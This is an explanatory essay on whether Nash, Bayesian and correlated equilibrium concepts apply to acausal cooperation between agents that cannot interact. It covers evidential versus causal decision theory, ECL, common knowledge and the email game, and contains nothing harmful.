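# Do equilibrium concepts apply to acausal cooperation between agents that cannot interact?

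## What does it mean to cooperate with someone you cannot reach?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents that cannot affect, observe or contact each other, and that rely instead on a connection between their choices. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses between acts based on its beliefs and desires, so a person counts, and a civilisation or a computer program might too. Ordinary cooperation depends on contact, because people make promises, watch whether others keep them, and stop dealing with those who don't. Agents without contact can do none of this, but they may still resemble each other. If two agents think alike, each one's decision is evidence about the other's, and philosophers disagree about whether such evidence can give an agent a reason to help someone it will never meet.

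That disagreement began in decision theory, the study of how a single agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. Game theory is relevant because each agent's result depends on what the others do. Game theorists usually analyse such situations by looking for an equilibrium, roughly a combination of choices and beliefs that fit together. It is far from obvious that agents with no contact can have beliefs that fit together.

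### The prisoner's dilemma in two sealed rooms

Ann and Bob sit in sealed rooms. Each must press one of two buttons, "cooperate" or "defect", once, without learning which the other presses. The table gives their payoffs, Ann's first. The payoffs measure everything each of them cares about, so neither values the other's payoff.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
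| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose also that Ann and Bob have identical decision procedures and the same information, and that both know it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gets the same effect with two artificial agents that run identical source code.

A strategy is a player's complete plan of action, which in this game is just a choice of button. A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the other players do. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her either way, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating.

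A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only its own. If Ann and Bob both defect, each gets 1 and would get 0 by switching alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could go from 2 to 3 by switching alone. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, even though both players would get more if both cooperated.

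The words "changing only its own" mean that the test imagines Ann switching while Bob stays where he is. But if their procedures are deterministic and receive the same inputs, Ann and Bob cannot press different buttons. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), concludes that a player who faces exact copies is choosing only between outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice. Ann would therefore be choosing between 2 each and 1 each.

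### How causal and evidential reasoning part

Whether Ann should accept that picture depends on how she ought to value an act whose result is uncertain. The usual measure is expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. These probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Theorists disagree about which kind of dependence should count.

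Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes. Ann's choice has no effect on Bob's, so under CDT she should use the same probability *s* that he cooperates, whichever button she presses. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 2*s*. Defecting has an expected utility of 3*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s*, so it is better by 1 whatever *s* is.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities Ann would hold on learning that she performs the act. Write *p* for the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann cooperates, and *q* for the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Then:

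- cooperating is worth 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*
- defecting is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

These averages are conditional expected utilities. Under EDT, Ann should cooperate when 2*p* is greater than 1 + 2*q*, that is, when *p* − *q* exceeds 1/2. For perfect copies, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so cooperating has an expected utility of 2 and defecting has 1. Under CDT, she should defect whatever *p* and *q* are.

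EDT can still favour cooperating when the resemblance is imperfect. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.2, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.6 while *p* stays at 0.9, cooperating is still worth 1.8, but defecting is worth 2.2. Ann is as confident as before that Bob will match her cooperation, but she should now defect, because he would probably cooperate even if she defected. Under EDT, her decision depends on how much her choice shifts the probability that he cooperates.

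The figure of 1/2 depends on these payoffs. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, worked out the rule for a version in which defecting earns a player a thousand dollars and cooperating gives the partner a million. Let *r* be the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. EDT recommends cooperating when the average of two probabilities, that the players match if one cooperates and that they match if one defects, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. These probabilities are *p* and 1 − *q*, so the condition reduces to *p* − *q* > *r*. In Ann and Bob's game, defecting adds 1 to one's own payoff and cooperating adds 2 to the other's, so *r* is 1/2. In Lewis's version *r* is 0.001, so the average has to exceed only 0.5005, and a partner whose choice is only slightly more likely than chance to match one's own would be similar enough.

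Lewis nonetheless rejected the evidential answer. He would defect no matter how alike the two players are or how certain they are of deciding alike, because a player's own choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million, and defecting adds a thousand either way. Defenders of cooperation point out that copies who cooperate get 2 each, while copies who defect get 1. Causal theorists reply that some situations reward irrational choices, and that the agent who did well would have done better still with the other act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this standard reply for Newcomb's problem, a close relative in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to do. Oesterheld points out that no experiment can settle this. If Ann cooperates with her copy Bob and collects 2, a causal theorist will say that Bob was going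 to cooperate anyway and that she could have had 3, and nobody can observe what she would have received by defecting.

Besides EDT, Treutlein lists functional decision theory and some revised versions of CDT as theories that favor cooperation. In functional decision theory, an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output wherever it runs. Superrationality, Hofstadter's idea that equally rational players in the same position make the same choice and should choose knowing this, also favors cooperation.

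Even a firm evidentialist will not cooperate with everyone, though. Cooperating with a causal decision theorist would be foolish, as Armstrong notes in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), because he will not cooperate in return. In that case *p* and *q* are both close to zero. The gap between *p* and *q* also closes when Ann has good independent evidence about Bob. Once someone reliable has told her which button he pressed, she learns almost nothing new from her own choice. Oesterheld thinks this is largely why such reasoning has little force between people on Earth, who usually know a fair amount about one another from other sources. Agents who can never observe each other lack that information, so their own choices could be stronger evidence for them.

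### From two rooms to a very large universe

Leslie (1991) imagined a universe whose two halves cannot influence each other, with himself in one half and his double in the other. He argued that he could get a bird killed in his double's half just by throwing a stone in the right way in his own. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causing for guaranteeing that things get done.

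Oesterheld turned this sort of thought into a practical proposal, which he called multiverse-wide superrationality and which is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Its starting point is that the universe is probably far larger than the part anyone can observe, perhaps infinite. If so, it probably contains a great many civilisations that no signal from Earth will ever reach. Some of their members presumably reason about decisions much as some humans do but want different things. If they care about what happens outside their own region, a stranger elsewhere can do something they value.

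In one of his examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can remove a bit more of it, which she values at 1, or help to create a society full of art and science, which distant agents who care about such things value at 100. Elsewhere there may be an agent who cares about art, has plenty of it around her, and could easily relieve a lot of suffering. The two can't exchange messages, and nobody can enforce a bargain between them or check that either has kept it. But if they reason alike, each agent's generosity is evidence that the other is generous too, and both do better when both are generous. Treutlein calls the situation of all such agents a collective prisoner's dilemma.

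Acausal cooperation does not require two agents to help each other. An agent may have reason to help strangers who could never help her, because her doing so is evidence that other agents, whom she cannot help, will help her.

Distant aliens will not be copies of anyone here, so *p* − *q* for any one of them may be tiny, but there are so many of them that cooperating can still be worthwhile. Oesterheld adapts a game from Hofstadter in which twenty people each choose between adding $2 to everyone else's payoff and adding $5 to their own. If the same *p* and *q* hold for each of the nineteen others, EDT compares 38*p* with 5 + 38*q*, and cooperates when *p* − *q* exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. With a million others, the threshold falls to 0.0000025. Oesterheld's own example has a billion agents, each 1% more likely to cooperate if one cooperates oneself, which gives an expected ten million extra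 cooperators. It is disputed whether one's choice is even that much evidence about what such agents will do.

Oesterheld calculates how much an agent should give up for strangers in an idealised case. Suppose *n* agents with unrelated values face the same choice and all decide alike. Each can produce an amount *b* of value for itself, or an amount *c* for each of *k* agents picked at random. If they all help, there are *n* acts of helping, and any given agent has a *k*/*n* chance of benefiting from each, so it can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c*, or *kc*. Helping is therefore better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. With one beneficiary per act, an agent should help whenever it can do more for the stranger than for itself, giving its own values no priority. This result depends heavily on the symmetry between the agents. Once they have different options and resources, it is no longer clear what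 one agent's generosity is evidence of.

ECL remains a small research field. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists work from 2017 to 2025 in its *Overview* and says that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

ECL is easy to confuse with acausal trade, in which the agents don't have to resemble each other. Each acausal trader has a detailed model of the other, perhaps because it knows the other's source code, and adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. This modelling connects their choices. In ECL, the agents' choices are already connected because they think alike, so nobody has to work out what a particular stranger will do. This makes ECL much less demanding. Oesterheld recommends it to humans, whereas writers on acausal trade mostly have superintelligent AI systems in mind. Mutual modelling is also difficult because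 each trader must work out what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the first trader does.

### Why the beliefs of separated agents may not match

The only beliefs in Ann's calculation were her own. She supplied *p* and *q*, compared two numbers and acted. An equilibrium, by contrast, is a property of several players' strategies and beliefs taken together.

Suppose Ann and Bob are no longer exact copies, and each has only a rough idea of the other. Ann thinks Bob is 90% likely to cooperate if she does and 20% likely if she defects, so she cooperates. Bob's figures for Ann are 60% and 30%, which give him an expected payoff of 1.2 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting, so he defects. Ann gets 0 and Bob gets 3. Both calculated correctly, but Ann could not have discovered from her own reasoning that her estimate of Bob didn't match how he would choose.

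People who can talk can make a fact common knowledge by announcing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Then one of them says so aloud. Now everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists call this common knowledge. A shared past can sometimes replace an announcement. Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store. Where she should go depends on where she expects him to go, which depends on where he expects her to go, and so on indefinitely. They meet at the coffee bar because they both love cappuccino and both know that they do.

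Agents in distant parts of a large universe hear no announcement, share no past, and never see results they could learn from. Exact copies with the same information might still coordinate, because they would automatically hold the same beliefs, but ECL concerns agents with different values and different evidence. Oesterheld says explicitly that he is not looking for the Nash equilibria of this game. Treutlein keeps the idea of equilibrium but uses a version that allows the players' choices to depend on one another. What could align such agents' beliefs so that any kind of equilibrium describes them?

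## What must players know for an equilibrium to describe them?

The definition of a Nash equilibrium mentions strategies and payoffs but not beliefs. Epistemic game theory studies what players believe about one another, including what they would have to know for their choices to form an equilibrium. Its theorists call a player rational if her strategy has the highest expected payoff given her beliefs about what the others will do. They normally hold those beliefs fixed while comparing her strategies, as a causal decision theorist would. Even under this simpler assumption, players' beliefs usually have to agree a great deal to guarantee an equilibrium.

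### Common knowledge of rationality

Rational players who know each other to be rational need not end up in a Nash equilibrium. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumed it is common knowledge that each player assigns probabilities to the others' choices and maximises expected payoff given those probabilities. He called the strategies consistent with these assumptions rationalizable. In a game with Bob, Ann can defend a rationalizable strategy with a belief about what Bob will do, defend that belief with another about what Bob expects her to do, and so on without end, never attributing to either of them a choice that isn't a best response to some belief about the other's choice. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the concept independently and noted that combinations of rationalizable strategies are not always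 Nash equilibria.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, defecting dominates cooperating, so only defecting is rationalizable, and Ann can work that out without knowing anything about Bob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) points out that this reasoning holds only if she takes his choice to be independent of hers.

Most games leave more open. Suppose the buttons in the sealed rooms now read "High" and "Low", and Ann and Bob want to press buttons with the same label.

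| | Bob presses High | Bob presses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann presses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann presses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both pressing High is an equilibrium, and so is both pressing Low. If Ann thinks Bob will press High with probability *x*, her expected payoff is 2*x* from High and 1 − *x* from Low, so she should press High when *x* is above 1/3. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will press Low, while Bob is certain that Ann will press High. She presses Low, he presses High, and both get 0. Each has chosen the best response to their own belief, but the outcome is neither of these equilibria.

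Common knowledge of rationality would not have helped them. Ann can think that Bob will press Low because he expects her to press Low, that he expects this because he thinks she expects him to press Low, and so on. Bob can reason the same way about Ann pressing High. Both lines of reasoning are consistent with common knowledge of rationality. Bernheim concludes that equilibrium depends on restrictions on what players expect, which rationality alone doesn't impose and which may or may not be plausible in a given game. In one of his examples, the only Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3, while two players who ignored it and tried to outguess each other, with equal chances of success, would average 3.5.

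### Knowing what the other player expects

The missing restrictions concern the players' expectations about one another. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for the weakest conditions that would guarantee an equilibrium. They first show that if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the rest. But people who choose at the same time usually don't know one another's choices, so the main results are about conjectures, the probabilities each player gives to the things the others might do. In these results, a player knows something if she gives it probability 1, and players have mutual knowledge of something if each of them knows it, whether or not they know that the others do.

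In a two-player game, each player has a conjecture, which is the probability they assign to each of the other's possible actions. The two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if the players have mutual knowledge of the payoffs, of each other's rationality and of each other's conjectures. Suppose Ann thinks Bob might take a certain action. She knows his payoffs, his conjecture about her and that he is rational, so that action must be a best response to his conjecture. The same holds for any action Bob thinks Ann might take. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, which is what an equilibrium requires if each player's strategy is taken to be the other's conjecture about them.

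This rules out the failure in the High–Low game. Ann was sure that Bob would press Low, but she could not have believed this if she had known that he was rational and was sure she would press High.

Three or more players need much more. They must have mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality, common knowledge of their conjectures, and a common prior. Aumann and Brandenburger explain a common prior by imagining that the players once had the same information and the same probabilities, and that their beliefs now differ only because they have since learned different things.

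They use an example to show why the common prior matters. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wins if the coins match and Colin wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take 2 for certain or bet on a match, which gives him 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the 2. Suppose instead that Matt agrees each of them is equally likely to show either side, but thinks there is a three in four chance that their coins will match. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. The three players can have common knowledge of the game, of everyone's rationality and of everyone's conjectures, and agree on how likely each player is to choose each action, yet still not be in equilibrium, because no single prior could have produced both Matt's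 beliefs and the other two's.

Matt's odd belief is that two other players' choices are connected. In evidential cooperation in large worlds, agents have beliefs of this kind about a vast number of strangers, and nothing obvious makes them agree on how strong the connections are. Ann and a distant alien also never started from a shared position and then learned different things. Their common prior would need some other basis. One candidate is the view that reason alone determines what anyone should believe before seeing evidence, but many philosophers reject it.

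Even two separated players would have trouble knowing each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how people could, though they don't want to make too much of it. A car buyer may know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and may know what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. This example depends on records of past customers, and no one has such records of agents outside the observable universe. If separated agents could simulate one another, they might learn each other's conjectures, though simulation has its own difficulties.

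These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can reach an equilibrium by chance while knowing very little, and two causal decision theorists will reach one in the prisoner's dilemma whatever they know about each other. So separated agents may be in equilibrium even if they know too little to meet these conditions, but that ignorance removes the usual reason to expect it.

### Do the usual justifications survive without contact?

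Game theorists have several accounts of how players might come to have matching beliefs. Most of them depend on some form of contact.

The simplest justification for expecting a Nash equilibrium is that the players talk first. Suppose they make an agreement that nobody can enforce. If the agreement isn't a Nash equilibrium, someone will have a reason to break it. If it is, Bernheim thinks each player will expect the others to keep it and so will keep it herself. He allows that a player could still rationally break it if she expected the others to do so. Dekel is less confident. In his discussion of two papers on the foundations of game theory, he reports that formal models of communication don't support the informal claim that talking leads to Nash equilibrium, even under fairly strong assumptions. This justification isn't available to agents who can't communicate.

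A second account is that players learn from experience what others will do. Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, thinks it implausible that people could reach correct expectations by pure introspection, and finds it more appealing to suppose that they gradually correct their mistakes as evidence accumulates. Bernheim objects that repetition doesn't explain equilibrium in the original game. To learn from repetition, players must realise that they are repeating the game, but then they are playing a new, longer game, in which they also have to choose a strategy without having seen the others'. For the longer game, a comment on the essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* cites Kalai and Lehrer (1993), who proved that rational players converge towards Nash play in a repeated game if their initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can actually happen. But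 that theorem requires players to observe each other's moves, so it doesn't apply to agents that cannot interact, who get no new evidence about each other's choices however often they act.

Weaker concepts don't avoid this problem. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a player's beliefs have to agree only with what she observes, so she may be wrong about things that never come up. In Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium, a player sorts situations into classes, knows only the average behaviour in each class, perhaps from rough statistics about past play, and expects that average in every situation in the class. Both concepts make sense for people with poor information about others. But if an agent has no information, no observation can contradict her beliefs, so any strategy that is a best response to some belief meets the self-confirming requirement.

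Ann could instead forecast by analogy, putting the people around her in the same class as distant agents and using her neighbours' average behaviour as her forecast for everyone. Jehiel requires this forecast to match the average over the whole class, weighted by how often each situation arises. If nearly all the members of the class are agents Ann will never observe, her forecast will be right only if her neighbours happen to be typical.

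Evolution can lead to an equilibrium without anyone reasoning about the others. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* traces the idea to Nash, who described large populations whose members gather evidence about which strategies work well. In the standard model, strategies that do better than average become more common and those that do worse become rarer. The process doesn't always settle on an equilibrium. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, come in three forms, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third, and their proportions keep cycling.

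In each case, a strategy spreads because of what it earns for those who use it. Agents earn nothing in return for helping regions that can't affect their own. If helping distant strangers uses up resources, selection within a region works against the generous, because the benefits from elsewhere reach them and their selfish neighbours alike, and would have arrived anyway. Evolution could still matter if similar conditions in distant places produced agents who think alike, which would give one of them some grounds for guessing how another reasons. But evolution would have adapted these agents to games with their neighbours, and they could carry the same habits into a game with strangers without being in equilibrium there.

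A mediator could also coordinate the players. She draws one of several combinations of strategies at random, using probabilities that everybody knows, and privately tells each player which part to play. If nobody gains by disobeying, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. Separated agents have no mediator who can reach them all. They could replace her with something they can all compute, such as the digits of pi, but they would first have to agree on which digits to use and which strategies each digit stands for. That is another coordination problem, and they are no better able to solve it than the original one.

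### Working out the answer from rationality alone

The remaining justification requires no contact between the players. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, traces it to Nash and to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose there is a correct theory of rational play, every player knows it, and it recommends exactly one strategy to each player. Each player can then work out what the others will do. If the recommended strategies were not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do better by deviating, which would make the theory self-defeating. A satisfactory theory must therefore recommend a Nash equilibrium. Agents in different galaxies could each follow this reasoning.

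But the argument has premises that separated agents may not satisfy. Van Damme states that it applies to players who act independently, and an evidentialist who faces her own copy denies that she and the copy act independently. The argument also works only if the theory picks one equilibrium in every game, and many games have several. Harsanyi and Selten published a general method for choosing among them in 1988. In his survey of the field, Van Damme finds that the requirements one might impose on a good equilibrium can easily conflict, and he expects the search for a universal solution to continue.

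An equilibrium analysis assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in. If a game has several equilibria and nothing in its description singles one out, it is doubtful that they know this. Dekel similarly asks how the players are supposed to know which equilibrium is right if game theorists don't. He adds that if something outside the model tells them, including that in the model might change the game. A single agent deciding under uncertainty is in a better position, because she can always choose the best act given her beliefs. Some writers think that players in a game should do the same and ignore equilibrium.

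Even a unique theory might not be enough. Bernheim quotes Luce and Raiffa's observation that if one's opponent might not conform to the equilibrium, it can be rational not to conform either. So each player must also expect the others to follow the theory, and expect them to expect that she will follow it too. Bernheim asks whether a reader playing against him would choose the equilibrium strategy or try to second-guess him, and he regards this as a question of psychology.

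### How much short of common knowledge will do?

The coordinated attack problem, a puzzle from computer science, suggests that players can fail to coordinate when they have only part of the infinite series of "everyone knows that everyone knows". Two generals camp on opposite hills with an enemy between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose his army. The first general sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn. The enemy may catch the messenger, so the first general won't attack until he knows that the message arrived. The second general sends a confirmation, but he can't be sure that it arrived. If the first general confirms receipt, he has the same doubt about his own message. No finite number of delivered messages makes the plan common knowledge.

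Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, turned this into a game with payoffs. There are two possible states, *a* and *b*, and two actions, A and B. Each player gains 1 if both choose A in state *a* or both choose B in state *b*. They get nothing if both choose the wrong action for the state. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 2 and the other gets 0. Rubinstein needed only the loss to be bigger than the gain and state *a* to be more likely than *b*, so this example gives *a* a probability of 60%.

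Ann learns which state it is. If it is *b*, her computer sends Bob's computer a message, his sends back a confirmation, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Ann and Bob see only how many messages their own computers have sent. One can now reason upwards from the case in which none arrives:

1. In state *a*, Ann plays A, since B can never do better there.
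2. If Bob receives nothing, the state is *a* with a probability of more than 99%. He plays A.
3. Suppose the state is *b*, and Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, which has a probability of 1%, or Bob's confirmation was, which has a probability of 0.99%. The first is slightly likelier, at about 50.25%, and in that case Bob plays A. B is therefore worth at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025, or about −0.51, while A is worth 0. She plays A.
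4. If Bob has received one message and no more, he faces the same odds about Ann, so he plays A too. The argument repeats for every higher number.

The players choose A in state *b* even after a hundred successful messages. If the state were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium and would give each a payoff of 1. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a real player who saw the number 17 on the screen would still choose A, and he regarded the result as a paradox.

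Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, offered a weaker substitute for common knowledge that doesn't require certainty. Something is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone's doing so, and so on without end. (This *p* is a level of confidence, unrelated to the *p* for Bob's cooperation.) If the players have common *p*-belief about the payoffs, with *p* close to 1, every equilibrium of the game with common knowledge has a close counterpart in which nobody can gain more than a little by deviating.

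Common *p*-belief also explains why the emails fail. Once Ann knows that the state is *b*, she should play B if she thinks Bob is at least 2/3 likely to play it. But however many messages have arrived, the last player to send one thinks that message is slightly more likely than not to have been lost. So state *b* never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* of 1/2 or more.

The result means that agents who exchange no messages don't need to be certain about each other, but they do need beliefs about each other's beliefs that stay reasonably confident at every level. Monderer and Samet proved that common *p*-belief always rests on an event that everyone believes with probability at least *p* whenever it occurs. A public announcement is such an event, and separated agents would need a substitute for it.

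### Common knowledge from a shared basis

Lewis, who criticized evidential cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, had earlier described in *Convention* (1969) how common knowledge can arise without an infinite exchange of messages. A state of affairs, called the basis, is enough if it meets three conditions: everyone in a group has reason to believe that it holds, it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and it indicates to everyone the fact that is to become common knowledge. Lewis's account concerns what people have reason to believe, so nobody has to think through the infinite series of beliefs about one another's beliefs.

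Common knowledge can be based on logic and mathematics rather than on a message or event. Every competent reasoner can prove that there are infinitely many primes, and can see that any other competent reasoner could prove it too. The same is true of the fact that the High–Low game has an equilibrium that is best for both players. If separated agents can build common knowledge in this way, then the coordinated attack problem shows only that unreliable messages are a bad way to create it. This is a good reply to the claim that agents without contact cannot have any common knowledge.

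Lewis's account of common knowledge works for people who share background information and standards of reasoning, and who believe the others share them too. A causal and an evidential decision theorist can prove the same theorems and still draw opposite conclusions about what to do in the prisoner's dilemma. So only some competent reasoners have a shared basis for knowing how the others will choose, and Ann can only estimate how many distant agents are among them. In some games a rough estimate is enough. In the High–Low game, she should press High if she thinks that more than a third of the agents she might be playing with would reason their way to High, even if all the rest press Low.

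Differences in values cause more trouble, because Ann can't deduce from a theorem what a distant agent wants or can do. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions include mutual knowledge of payoffs. When players lack this knowledge, game theorists follow Harsanyi and treat each player's values and circumstances as a type. The players don't know each other's types, but they are assumed to know and agree on the probability of each type. Perhaps agents everywhere could derive those probabilities from the laws of physics and general facts about how intelligent life evolves, but they would have to start from the same prior and do a calculation that no human could do today.

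Even if they succeeded, they could still be stuck. In a version of the High–Low game where matching on High gives Ann 2 and Bob 1, and matching on Low gives Ann 1 and Bob 2, both can prove that each of these outcomes is an equilibrium. But for any argument for High based on the payoffs, there is an equally good argument for Low with the players' roles swapped, so reasoning that is equally open to both of them can't select either. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each presses the button for their own favourite outcome with probability 2/3. Each then has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either would get by giving way. People on Earth often settle such cases by choosing the option that stands out, but Bernheim notes that this fails when the players come from different groups. When two people have to meet in New York but haven't arranged a place, natives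 go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place stands out for both.

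## What do the standard equilibria tell such agents to do?

Players need matching beliefs only when their best choice depends on what the others will do. In the games that theorists use to model evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), it often doesn't, at least by the usual test. An agent can then work out that her best act is to ignore what the others want, without knowing anything about them. So a defender of standard game theory can admit that agents without contact know little about each other, and still hold that equilibrium concepts apply to them and that they shouldn't cooperate.

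### Why the others' contributions cancel

Theorists model distant agents with a Bayesian game, in which each player knows her own type but has only probabilities for the others' types. Her strategy specifies an act for every type she might have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each type's act maximizes that type's expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other players' types and given the strategies they follow. As with an ordinary Nash equilibrium, one compares a player's acts while holding everyone else's strategy fixed.

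In Treutlein's model of ECL, each player is a civilisation in its own region of the universe. Its type covers what it values and what it can do for the values of other types. He usually assumes that values are additively separable, meaning that the value a player receives is the sum of separate contributions from each player, including itself. He also assumes that a contribution depends only on the act and the types of the giver and receiver, not on their regions. Total utilitarians, who add up well-being everywhere, have separable values. Average utilitarians don't, because adding a moderately happy person here raises the average only if people elsewhere are, on average, less happy than that person.

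Treutlein's Proposition 36 states that in any game of this kind, every player in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium simply does what is best by its own values in its own region. To see why, write *v*(*a*) for what an agent's act *a* contributes to its own values, and *K* for the total it expects to receive from everyone else. For any two acts *a* and *b*:

- expected utility of *a* = *v*(*a*) + *K*, and expected utility of *b* = *v*(*b*) + *K*
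- the difference between them = *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*)

The others' strategies stay the same whichever act the agent chooses, so *K* is the same in both cases and cancels. If a single act is best for each type, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

Treutlein's proposition doesn't really need players to share the same beliefs about each other's acts, an assumption he thinks is generally too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation brings those beliefs into line. Two civilisations could disagree wildly about *K*, and *K* would still make no difference to either one's choice. They don't need a common prior or knowledge of each other's rationality, and apart from ties, they don't have to choose among several equilibria. Agents with separable values therefore have nothing to coordinate, which is a strong answer to the worry that nothing could coordinate them.

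One of Treutlein's examples shows how this can leave them worse off. There are two types of player, with different values, and each player is equally likely to be either. A player can act generously, which gives 2 to every player, or selfishly, which gives 3 to every player of its own type (itself included) and nothing to the rest. With only one other player, universal selfishness is better than universal generosity. Each player gets 3 from its own act and an average of 1.5 from the other's, or 4.5 in all, compared with 4 if both are generous. With ten other players, universal generosity is better. It gives each player 2 + 20 = 22, compared with an average of 3 + 15 = 18 if everyone is selfish.

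The equilibrium act is the selfish one in both cases, because a player gets 3 from its own act if it is selfish and 2 if it cooperates, and the number of other players affects only *K*. With a billion others, universal selfishness would leave each player almost 500 million worse off than universal cooperation, but the equilibrium would be the same. A defender of the standard answer will say that no player can gain those 500 million through its own choice, because it decides only whether to give up 1.

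If values aren't separable, an agent's best act can depend on what happens elsewhere, so agents again face the difficulty of forming matching beliefs. An average utilitarian, for example, would need a view about how happy distant people are. But she would still choose whatever best served her own values, given what she expected the others to do, so she would help strangers only when that served those values.

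### Correlated equilibrium

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are probabilistically independent given their types. Ann already knows her type, so her choice gives her no further evidence about Bob's. ECL depends on choices providing such evidence, so one might expect that the independence assumption rules out cooperation and that a more permissive concept would allow it.

Aumann introduced a more permissive concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. It is a probability distribution over combinations of acts, and the players' acts may depend on each other in any way. For each act a player has some chance of choosing, no other act may give her a higher expected payoff when both payoffs are calculated using the probabilities of the others' acts given that she is to choose the original act.

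Such a distribution could come from a mediator, but Aumann's later work doesn't require one. *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict* (Frahm, 2016) describes his model, in which each possible state of the world settles what every player does, and each player has partial information about which state is actual. Aumann concluded that players who share a common prior and always choose rationally given their information will be in a correlated equilibrium. The players don't have to randomise, because the probabilities express their uncertainty about what the others will do. The concept could therefore describe agents in different galaxies whose choices are correlated only because they think alike.

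Correlation can raise both players' payoffs. In the version of the High–Low game in which Ann prefers to match on High and Bob prefers to match on Low, independent randomising gives each of them 2/3 on average. If they could both see the same coin, they could press High on heads and Low on tails, and each would average 1.5. Neither would want to deviate alone, since they would then get 0.

Correlated equilibrium doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann and Bob are exact copies, so that there is a 50% chance that both cooperate and a 50% chance that both defect. If Ann is to cooperate, she can be certain that Bob will too, and she gets 2. The test for a correlated equilibrium compares this with the 3 she would get by defecting while Bob still cooperated. The distribution fails the test, even though it gives no probability to the outcome in which she gets 3.

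The same thing happens with any degree of correlation. Let *p* be the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann does. Cooperating is worth 2*p* to her. In the test, she evaluates defecting with the same *p*, which gives 1 + 2*p*, so defecting gains her 1, just as it does under CDT. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore the one in which both always defect.

Under EDT, Ann compares 2*p* with 1 + 2*q*, where *q* is the probability that Bob cooperates given that she defects. The test for a correlated equilibrium instead compares 2*p* with 1 + 2*p*. Treutlein sets the concept aside because, although it allows the players' acts to be correlated, it ignores the evidence that a deviation would give about what the others do. The separable games above give the same result, since *K* may now vary with the act an agent is to perform but doesn't change if she deviates from it.

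### Should Ann compare her acts against the same Bob?

Everything so far depends on comparing cooperation and defection while keeping Bob's act fixed. The main philosophical defence for this comes from causal decision theory (CDT). Lewis made the connection explicit by arguing that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. In his version of Newcomb's problem, an agent may take a thousand dollars, and also gets a million if and only if a predictor has predicted that she won't take the thousand. Lewis turns this into the prisoner's dilemma by removing inessential details one at a time.

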